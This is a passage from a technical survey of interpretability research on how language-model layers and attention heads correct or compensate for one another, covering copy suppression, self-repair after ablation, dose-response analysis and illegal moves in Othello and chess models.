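Values this low are very unlikely to arise by chance. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and pairs of random vectors with that many dimensions have an average similarity of 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations below the mean. Real contributions are less varied than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These pairs averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations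 below their mean.

The mismatched pairs also rule out the possibility that neighbouring layers always write the same two opposite vectors, because those vectors would oppose each other at mismatched tokens too.

When the researchers pooled the similarities from all layers and tokens, the values formed a large peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip around −0.1. They counted every value below −0.1 as a correction. The two peaks could mean that correction switches on and off, or they could come from two groups of layers, since correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model.

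Models learn this opposition during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, which has public checkpoints, it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible in the middle layers by 21%. It then spread to more layers and grew stronger. Two later OLMo models developed it in the same way.

How often layers correct each other depends on the token. In texts that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in response to 100 requests, a line break had an average of 12.4 corrections across the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, while the word "sustainability" had 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more corrections than ordinary English words. Patrawala and colleagues think correction is more frequent where a token's meaning depends on its context. They also found about one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. The marker at the start of a text, which has no context, had no corrections.

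Some of the highest averages are weaker evidence than they seem. "Jul" and "Today" each occur exactly 100 times, always with the same number of corrections. They most likely come from a date line that the chat format inserts before every request, so they are effectively one example repeated 100 times.

### Whether the next layer responds

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether neighbouring layers oppose each other only because both respond to the same earlier information. They multiplied one layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer received it. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer opposed it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the contribution completely, some layers, especially early ones, instead wrote in its direction and partly replaced it. The next layer therefore responds to what is in the stream, and the opposition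 is correction in the mechanical sense. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, likewise found individual components that oppose a model's main true-or-false signal even when the model is intact.

The response may not be specific to the previous layer. A layer reads only the running total, which doesn't record which layer added what. If it dampens large changes of any kind, scaling a random vector or the contribution of a much earlier layer could give a similar line. These controls would show whether a layer responds specifically to the one before it.

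Patrawala and colleagues next asked which parts of a contribution the following layer removes. They calculated the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. They obtained 4,096 perpendicular directions from the symmetric part of this matrix, each with a number $\lambda$. If the input moves by one unit in one of these directions, the layer adds about $\lambda$ units in the same direction, so the stream ends up with about $1+\lambda$ units. The layer erases the change when $\lambda$ is −1, leaves it alone when $\lambda$ is 0 and increases it by half when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

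For 50 cases of correction, the researchers took the fifty directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output. The $\lambda$ values for these directions clustered near −1, with a smaller cluster near 0.5. In 50 cases without correction, the values clustered at 0. A correcting layer therefore erases some parts of the previous layer's contribution and strengthens others, rather than shrinking all of it evenly. The fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so less is known about the rest.

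### Rejected proposals or relocated information

Patrawala and colleagues interpret these results as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, whose attention heads bring in more context, removes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would leave only "million".

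This is close to what the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis predicts, if the proposals are unreliable rules and the next layer corrects them. The hypothesis also fits the higher rate of correction at tokens that depend on context. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not test it. They showed that the next layer removes something, but not that what it removes is wrong, as the hypothesis requires.

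Alternatively, a later layer may be correcting how much an earlier layer wrote. In most of these models, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream before each set of heads or neurons reads it, which removes information about the stream's overall size. A layer might therefore write the right content but too much of it, and the next layer would have to subtract some.

OLMo 2 provides evidence that the opposition between layers is more than a simple adjustment of the stream's scale. Its heads and neurons read the stream without first rescaling it, and the opposition persists. Gemma 2 is a weaker test because it still rescales the stream before each layer reads it, which removes information about the stream's size. It also rescales what each layer writes, and its layers oppose each other even more strongly than those of its predecessor. The selective pattern of erasing and strengthening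 is further evidence against a simple adjustment of scale.

Layers might also erase information to free space for something new. Patrawala and colleagues find this puzzling, because waiting a few layers would let more of the model use the information first. Their objection depends on the assumption that later layers would use it. If only the next layer uses an intermediate result, it is best to clear it immediately, and clearing it wouldn't imply that it was wrong.

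The next layer may also move information to a new direction without losing it. To turn a vector by an angle $\theta$, a layer must add a vector whose component along the original direction is $\cos\theta - 1$ times the original length. For a right angle this is −1, where the Jacobian results had their main peak. A layer that moves a feature to a perpendicular direction would therefore appear to erase it, although the information would still be in the stream. This would fit Oskin's finding that most of a layer's fixed map is a rotation. It can't explain the smaller peak at 0.5, since $\cos\theta - 1$ is never positive.

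The number example could help separate these explanations. In "808,202", the right scale is "thousand", so if layers propose and reject, the next layer should now keep "thousand" and remove "million". If that layer only relocates features, both scales should still be readable from the stream in their new positions. Another test is to subtract a fixed map's prediction from each layer's contribution and check whether the remainder still opposes the previous layer. A fixed map can't select which proposals to remove based on context, so any remaining opposition would be better evidence for propose-and-reject.

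Whichever explanation is right, a rule that fires in the wrong context may do no harm if the next layer removes its output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could be why features extracted from a single layer often match the text poorly. Someone looking for unreliable heuristics in only one layer could also count a misfire that never affects the answer.

### A head that suppresses copying

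Researchers know much more about what one corrector in GPT-2 small opposes, and when. This attention head stops the model from repeating "love" after "All's fair in love and". It attends to the word that earlier components are about to repeat and lowers that word's logit, a behaviour McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression.

The head's fixed matrices show that this works for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues gave the head the vector that represents a prediction of a certain token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match was that same token. They then checked what the head writes after attending to a token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

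GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score predictions, so the first result could have meant only that the head matches identical tokens. But the match became much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction vector with the model's representation of the token as an input, so the head is responding to predictions.

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of the output from each that lowers the token's own logit. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average did. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does on ordinary web text, and for 88.1%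 in the 1% of cases where the head matters most. The researchers can't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

On the task with Mary and John, the same head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. On sequences of random tokens that repeat, it lowers the token that would correctly continue the repetition. On ordinary text the head improves the model's predictions overall, though it might seem harmful to someone who studied only these two tasks. In a passage about a university in Beijing, for example, it helps prevent the model from writing "Beijing" again too soon.

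This corrector is itself a heuristic. When the model is about to repeat a word from the text, the corrector lowers that word's score, as if it were too high. This is right often enough to be useful, but it happens just as readily when the repetition is correct. In the Mary and John example, the correction usually isn't strong enough to change the answer.

The other two measurements can miss a head like this one. GPT-2 shows no sign of opposition between neighbouring layers, yet it contains this head, one of the clearest known correctors. The head responds to a prediction that may have built up over many layers, and its effect on one word hardly changes the overall direction of its layer's output. Oskin's search for components that reject particular tokens also included GPT-2, but it compared medians over a hundred pairs of ordinary passages. Half of this head's benefit comes from 5% of the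 tokens it helps to predict, so it could easily leave a median unchanged.

McDougall and colleagues considered three reasons why such heads might develop. First, the heads might undo the crude copying of earlier heads. The researchers proposed testing this by checking whether suppression develops at the same time as copying. Second, they might keep the model from becoming overconfident. This head does make predictions less concentrated, whereas most heads make them more concentrated. Third, they might compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix for both inputs and outputs, but a weaker form of copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

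### Copying without its corrector

Copying developed first in the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin followed through training. Early in training, the models' accuracy on the task with Mary and John fell below chance. It also fell below 50% in each of nine other runs of the 160-million-parameter model, to an average of 27.7%. These runs used a different random seed, data order or starting parameters. Results were similar with new names and new sentences.

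Even so, the model would not have written the wrong name in most of these sentences. At the lowest point of the dip, it wrongly favored the repeated name over the correct one, with average probabilities of 2.4% and 1.2%, but it ranked many other words above both.

To confirm that the early heads copy names, Dahiya and Blondin changed what these heads read at the repeated name's first mention, and the heads then supported the substituted name instead. The head that would later oppose them developed very quickly. The table gives this head's attention to the name's second mention and its direct effect on that name's score in the 160-million-parameter model.

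| Point in training | Attention to the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy (step 2,000) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 1,000 steps later | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Over the same period, the second mention, which shows that a name has occurred twice, went from favouring the wrong answer to helping the model reject it. At the lowest point, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's activations at the second mention with random noise, and the average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.17, so the model did better without the information. At the end of training, the same change lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34.

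Transplanting the later head into the early checkpoints raised accuracy to between 69% and 89%, depending on the model. The early models were running on their own activations, so they must already have had the information the head needs. They lacked a component that used it against the repeated name. The head isn't the only such component. The fully trained models still chose the right name in 78% to 99% of cases when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with an average.

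One would expect this if a model had learned a useful but unreliable rule before learning to correct it. The rule failed on a recognisable type of sentence, so consistently that the model did worse than guessing.

Suppression develops after copying, but this doesn't prove that copying caused it. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may make suppression slower to learn. Dahiya and Blondin note that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or altering how copying develops during training. A simpler experiment, ablating the copying heads in the finished model, could show whether the later head responds to their output or lowers the score of any name that occurs twice.

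Fully trained models also make mistakes when a word's probability rises and nothing lowers it in time. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the logit lens to track the probability of a word that a model has been told not to use, across all 28 layers (0 to 27). The probability stays close to zero up to layer 21, then rises whether or not the model will obey. It peaks around layer 25 and falls when the model obeys, but keeps rising when the model fails. In failures where the context strongly favoured the word, the instruction lowered its final probability only from 94% to 86%.

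Part of this contrast is unavoidable, since a model that avoids a word must end with a lower probability for it than one that uses it. The more informative result is that the word's score rises even when the model obeys the instruction to avoid it, and falls only in the last few layers. These layers may be responding to the rising score, as the copy-suppression head does, or acting on the instruction directly.

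## Removing components: what compensation shows about correction

When researchers remove a component of a language model, such as an attention head, later components often make up for some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, seems to support the idea that a network's rules correct each other, since a network that can cope with a missing rule might also cope with one that misfires. But it is evidence about correction only if the components that compensate are also active in normal use, when nothing has been removed.

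### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which took over the copying after an ablation, were an early case of compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that test factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

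Ablating a layer should do at least as much damage as losing its direct contribution to the output, because later layers may also depend on it. In tests on a language model, ablation did less damage than this for most layers and prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although the later layers only partly made up for the loss.

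McGrath and colleagues also noticed that neurons in several late layers, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Like the first change, this raises the logit and so counts as compensation, but it happens because layers subtract less from the logit, not because a layer adds more to it.

Dropout could have explained the effect, since it makes a model practise working with missing parts. But this model had trained without it.

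### Measuring the repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

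"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated every attention head in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of text and ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss on average, which is called self-repair. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

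Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream a little smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, the effect on the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution is recovered, even though no other component has changed its output. In Pythia-1B, no heads or neurons come after the last attention heads, so none can compensate when one of these heads is removed, but some of these heads still showed self-repair.

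Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair. Normalisation rescales the residual stream, which multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor. This can restore the model's confidence but can't change which answer ranks first, so this part of self-repair has little to do with correcting errors.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components have written, and erase less after an ablation. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

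### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that the components that seem to repair the damage were responding to the removed component all along, and that ablation doesn't reveal this because it tests only one alternative value. They therefore changed the signal gradually.

The researchers asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in a single attribute. For example, one might place a landmark in Paris and the other in Rome. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that separated true statements from false ones. They call these neurons the core.

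They then set the core to chosen values and expressed each value as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, $m$ is the midpoint between that activation and the one on the partner statement, and $v$ is the new value. At a dose of 1 the model is intact. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements, and a dose of −1 inverts it, so the core behaves as if the input were the partner statement.

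On this scale, the usual ablations are haphazard. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero then gives the true statement a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as a full inversion. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was supposed to delete.

Replacing the neuron's activation with its average gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 when the two activations are nearly equal. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Copying the activation from a random statement in the same task leaves the signal alone about half the time and inverts it otherwise. This may explain some of the noise in earlier studies, although Rushing and Nanda took their replacement values from unrelated text.

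### One neuron in Llama

To find out how later components respond, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to the correct verdict at every dose. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. A positive contribution $E$ supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Within the core's natural range, from −1 to 1, the contributions nearly followed a straight line:

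$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and $\gamma$ is its response to the core's signal. The researchers call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

Neuron 8972 in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B is a counterweight, which works slightly against the right verdict in the intact model. Its effects on true and false statements add up to an "own" of about −0.03 and a $\gamma$ of about −0.064. At a dose of 1, which is the intact model, the line gives −0.09, close to the measured −0.10. At a dose of 0, the neuron still works against the right verdict, but the effect shrinks to −0.03. At −1, the line gives +0.03 and the measured value is +0.04, so the neuron now supports the right verdict.

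The neuron still pushes against whatever the core signals. This now favors the right verdict because the core signals the wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues also report that the neuron's contribution rises to +0.25 at a dose of −7, but that dose is far outside the core's natural range, and the line would predict about +0.42 there. Most responses level off beyond −1, and the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

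The same reasoning explains why a counterweight looks like a repairer when the signal is simply removed. Suppose the core adds 2 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 1 in response. Removing the core eliminates both contributions, so the margin falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda's formula would subtract this drop from the core's direct contribution of 2 and give a self-repair of 1, although no other component has replaced that contribution.

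The Llama neuron's effect is tiny compared with the model's total true-or-false effect of 7.8. Other counterweights matter more. The effect of a neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 at a dose of 1 to +1.1 at a dose of −1, which restored 17% of the margin lost to the inversion on true statements and 25% on false ones. The effect of one in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to −1.0. That neuron still opposed the right verdict, but its weaker opposition would have counted as repair in an ablation study.

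### How well the law holds up

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and attention-head directions that could receive the core's signal. The contributions of 68 of them changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The test only required a slope different from zero, so it doesn't show that each of the 68 responses is a straight line.

Doses not used to fit the line provide better evidence for it. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between those already measured, and joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the contributions even better. The results therefore show a smooth response that is close to a line.

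A smooth average doesn't completely rule out switches, because each measurement is an average over about 500 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average would still change gradually. Plotting individual pairs would help settle this.

The strength of the response also has a basis in the model's weights. A neuron's $\gamma$ tended to be larger when the pattern that activates the neuron more closely matched the direction in which the core writes to the stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict whether $\gamma$ is positive or negative. The researchers found the same counterweights in the models before they were trained to follow instructions, so the counterweights form during pretraining.

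They then checked the law on a circuit that other researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small, the one for the task with Mary and John. The core consisted of two of the name movers, and ten of the circuit's other heads were in later layers. Seven of those ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was the copy-suppression head, with a $\gamma$ of −0.89, and the next strongest had −0.13. Five of the other six were backup name movers. Much of what looked like backup heads compensating may therefore have been one head suppressing less.

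An eighth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which became almost straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head. The copy-suppression head had therefore evidently been passing on much of the core's signal.

### Opposition without selectivity

A counterweight opposes the core even in the intact model, so it is a corrector in the mechanical sense. For these components at least, self-repair reveals opposition that was there before the damage. But the law doesn't make that opposition stronger when the core is wrong, and a counterweight has the same effect as giving the core less weight.

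A counterweight that cancels part of the core's signal can help or hurt. Suppose the core adds 5 for the wrong verdict and the rest of the model adds 3 for the right one. Cancelling half of the core's signal changes the right verdict's margin from −2 to +0.5, which corrects the error. If the core is right and the rest of the model is wrong, the same counterweight changes the margin from +2 to −0.5, which creates an error. Whether the counterweight improves accuracy depends on whether the core or the rest of the model is right more often when they disagree.

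The term "counterweight" also covers components that don't oppose the verdict in the intact model. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" is +0.095 and $\gamma$ is −0.093, so the neuron contributes almost nothing at a dose of 1 and about +0.095 at a dose of 0, as a backup would. The law describes such a neuron accurately but doesn't show whether it is a backup or a source of independent evidence that the core normally suppresses.

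The study covers one true-or-false task and one answer position. The researchers also selected components whose weights raise or lower words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for models in general. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other components could stay inactive until an ablation activates them.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream, while inverting it may not.

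### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated released opposition from backup and measured how each changes with model size. They used the task with Mary and John and six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they weakened or removed the heads that retrieve the right name until those heads' direct contribution had fallen by about 0.8 logits. They then divided the recovery into three parts: weaker suppression by two copy-suppression heads, changes in all other heads and neurons, and normalisation.

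| Parameters | Contribution lost | Released suppression | Other heads and neurons | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
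| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the three smaller models, the recovery was larger than the loss, so the damage slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. In the three larger ones, more than half of the loss reached the output. The repair came mostly from released suppression in the smallest model and entirely from other heads in the next two. Self-repair therefore has more than one source even on one task and in one family of models, which fits Rushing and Nanda's conclusion better than the idea of a single mechanism.

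The two sources of compensation also respond to different changes. Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while the rest of the model still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they had after a full ablation, so they were responding directly to the retrieval heads. The backup heads' average response disappeared or became slightly negative, so they seem to react to changes elsewhere in the model.

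Larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 backup heads in the largest model at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.88, compared with 0.58 when the heads were free to change. Yet all the heads outside the damaged and suppressing groups had together restored only 0.07. Harmful changes in some heads may be cancelling helpful changes in others, but the researchers have not tested this.

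Gupta and colleagues also applied the logit lens to undamaged models, which gives more direct evidence about correction. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the other name rises above its final level in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, the lead is greatest at the output. The copy-suppression heads remove about 25% of the final lead in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and rely on later heads to reduce the lead.

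If so, the suppression corrects an excess rather than a wrong answer. In four models the researchers followed through training, suppression broadly grew and shrank with the overshoot. However, the overshoot depends on what the correct name is compared with. Its lead over the average of all other tokens rose, on average, all the way to the output.

### Compression and corrupted inputs

Developers often save memory by storing a model's weights with less precision. This method, called quantization, also damages the model's components. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits and measured how much of the heads' lost contribution appeared as a fall in the logit difference. This share was 55% in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

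A compression method that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a large one. But the researchers compressed only the retrieval heads and left the copy-suppression heads intact, which ordinary compression would not do. When they instead removed half of a model's heads at random, the amount of repair did not steadily rise or fall with model size. The models also solve this task with an average logit difference of about 4, so losing half a logit would seldom change the answer.

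Damage can also come from the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers made only of attention layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors, but a 10-layer model still got half of its answers right when they corrupted 40% of the numbers in new sequences.

To trace the recovery, they copied activations from a run on the clean sequence into a run on the corrupted one. In the first layer, copying had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at clean positions, and near the last layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model predicts the next number. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift when they answered questions with replaced or misspelled words.

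Recovering from a corrupted input need not involve correction. Given 2, 4, 97, 8, 10, a model could predict 12 by giving the 97 little weight, because the other numbers are enough to show the pattern. Garg and Beck describe this kind of recovery as related to self-repair after ablation but distinct from it.

They also ablated up to all eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model, and accuracy stayed close to normal. They infer that the recovery doesn't depend on any particular layer's heads. But they averaged accuracy over the layers they ablated, which could hide a large drop from ablating one of them.

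Their analysis of failures fits the limits of the dose law. They moved the model's final-position activation step by step from its clean value to its corrupted one. For small steps, the logit changed almost in proportion, whether or not the model had recovered. Over the full distance, it departed from proportionality several times more when the model had failed than when it had recovered. In both studies, the model responds predictably to moderate disturbances but less so to large ones.

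### Three mechanisms with the same result

Removing a signal completely can't show which of these mechanisms is responsible. Suppose again that the core adds 2 to the margin and that removing it lowers the margin by only 1. At least three kinds of component could produce this result:

- a backup that stays inactive until the signal is almost gone and then adds 1;
- a counterweight that always cancels half of the signal;
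- a selective corrector that cancels only the part of the signal above 1.

| Component | Its contribution in the intact model | Fall in margin without the signal | Fall in margin with half the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Selective corrector | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The backup is redundant in normal use, while the counterweight and the selective corrector oppose the core all the time, so observing the intact model is enough to tell the backup from the other two. Telling those two apart requires testing at least one more dose.

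Accuracy is an even cruder measure of compensation. When Llama3-8B still solved most problems without one rule's neurons, the other rules may have been enough without any of them changing their output after the removal.

Testing more doses still wouldn't show whether the opposition prevents mistakes. Researchers would have to compare cases in which the core is naturally right with cases in which it is naturally wrong, and check whether later components oppose it more when it is wrong. Ahmad and colleagues kept only pairs of statements that the model had judged correctly, so researchers can't use their data to answer this question.

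## Illegal moves by Othello models

Ablations and edits show how a network reacts to damage, but researchers can also test the hypothesis on the mistakes of an undamaged network, which in Othello are illegal moves. If misfiring rules cause these moves, researchers should be able to find those rules.

### Two ways to count illegal moves

Li and colleagues tested whether their network's top choice of move was legal in partial games it had not seen in training. After training on random games, the top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions. The rate was 0.02% when they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and 93.29% for an untrained network. A network trained on championship games chose an illegal move in 5.17% of positions. It was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the smaller dataset may explain the higher rate as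 well as the players' strategy.

At an error rate of 0.01%, a model chooses an illegal move about once every 170 games. It should therefore make roughly 20,000 such errors on the 3.8 million random games that Li and colleagues set aside for testing, which is more than enough to study.

The top-choice test is lenient because it counts an illegal move as an error only if the network scores it above every legal move. Cao and colleagues instead had the network generate 1,000 games, choosing each move at random according to its predicted probability. Of these games, 115 contained an illegal move. About 0.2% of all moves were illegal, roughly twenty times the error rate for top choices.

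They also used the predicted probabilities to calculate the cumulative risk of at least one illegal move in a game, which reached 7.1% by move 58. Because this risk is cumulative, it would rise even if late moves were no riskier than early ones. The figure is lower than the 115 games in 1,000 would suggest, probably because the average at each move covers only games that are still legal, which excludes many of the riskiest games.

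Illegal moves sampled from the network's output probabilities are weak evidence of faulty rules, because softmax gives every move a probability above zero. Suppose a position has 10 legal and 50 illegal moves, and every legal move's logit is 8 points higher than every illegal one's. The illegal moves then have a combined probability of 0.17%, even though the network has separated them perfectly from the legal ones. An illegal top choice is better evidence, since it means that an illegal move has a higher logit than every legal one.

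### Detecting inserted violations

Cao and colleagues subdivide their three classes of illegal move by how much of the board one has to know to rule a move out. Occupied squares are the easiest to rule out. Empty squares with no neighbouring discs are also easy, but an empty square next to an opposing disc requires checking whether a friendly disc lies at the other end of the line. Moves that only the other player could make are the hardest to rule out.

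This order suggests a test of the hypothesis. The network detects almost exactly which squares are occupied, but it seems to work out their colours with less reliable rules, such as the one triggered by A4. Its illegal top choices should therefore mostly be empty squares, after allowing for how many empty and occupied squares the board has.

The researchers trained linear probes on the network's layer 5 activations just after the network had read a move. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified each move as legal or as one of the three types of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate for moves to occupied squares.

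They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations $z$ travel from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|$$

The detector measures each step against the usual length at that point in legal games. Steps tend to be unusually short after an illegal move, so it then compares the four steps starting at the suspected move with the four before it. The researchers scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher score than a random legal one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The detector reached about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares.

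The result improved to about 0.75 when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The autoencoder was the best of eight compared on the same 500 games, so the figure may be slightly too high.

The detector isn't yet practical. At the threshold the researchers chose, the version without an autoencoder catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. If 0.2% of moves are illegal, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every illegal move it caught.

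Cao and colleagues tested the probes and the detector only on illegal moves that they had inserted themselves. They took legal games, replaced one move with a random illegal one and left the later moves unchanged. The network would hardly ever have chosen most of these moves. When it does choose an illegal move, something in its activations has led it to treat that move as legal, so a probe that reads the same activations may make the same mistake. The 115 games in which the network itself chose an illegal move would provide a more direct test.

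### Leaving the familiar path

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly in familiar games and still fail in unusual ones. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with the networks that Li and colleagues had trained on championship and random games. They had each network play its top move at every turn, but sometimes replaced that move with another legal one, either chosen at random or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of games that remained legal.

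| Chance of replacing each move | Championship training, random replacement | Championship training, least likely move | Random training, random replacement | Random training, least likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

If each of 60 moves has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of games will have no replacements. Those games should all stay legal, so only about a quarter of the games with replacements can have stayed legal. A single unexpected move was usually enough to make the championship network break the rules.

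When the same network predicts moves in real championship games, its top-ranked move is illegal about three times per game on average. It made no illegal moves in games it played by itself, presumably because always choosing the top-ranked move kept it in positions that resemble its training data. This is consistent with the idea that errors occur in rare situations, but also with the network having memorised common sequences of moves.

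Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the one trained on championship games almost never did. However, the test counts a move as allowed only if the network gives it a probability of at least 1%. A legal but poor move might get 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after the other, and one such difference among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail. Some of the championship network's failures may therefore reflect what it learned about strategy. The replacement test doesn't have this problem because it only checks whether moves are legal.

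More data doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained transformers on chess games, including one on 16 million games between human players. In ordinary test games, 99.85% of that model's moves were legal. Against an opponent that moved at random, it made an illegal move or wrongly ended the game in 11% of games that began with familiar openings and 50% of games that began with 60 random moves.

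In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) trained a network on real games of Othello and chess and tested it on random ones. When it generated an illegal move, its attention also failed to capture a causal structure among the moves. This connects the network's mistakes to its internal state, but the measure is general and doesn't identify any particular rule.

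### The whole board or enough of it

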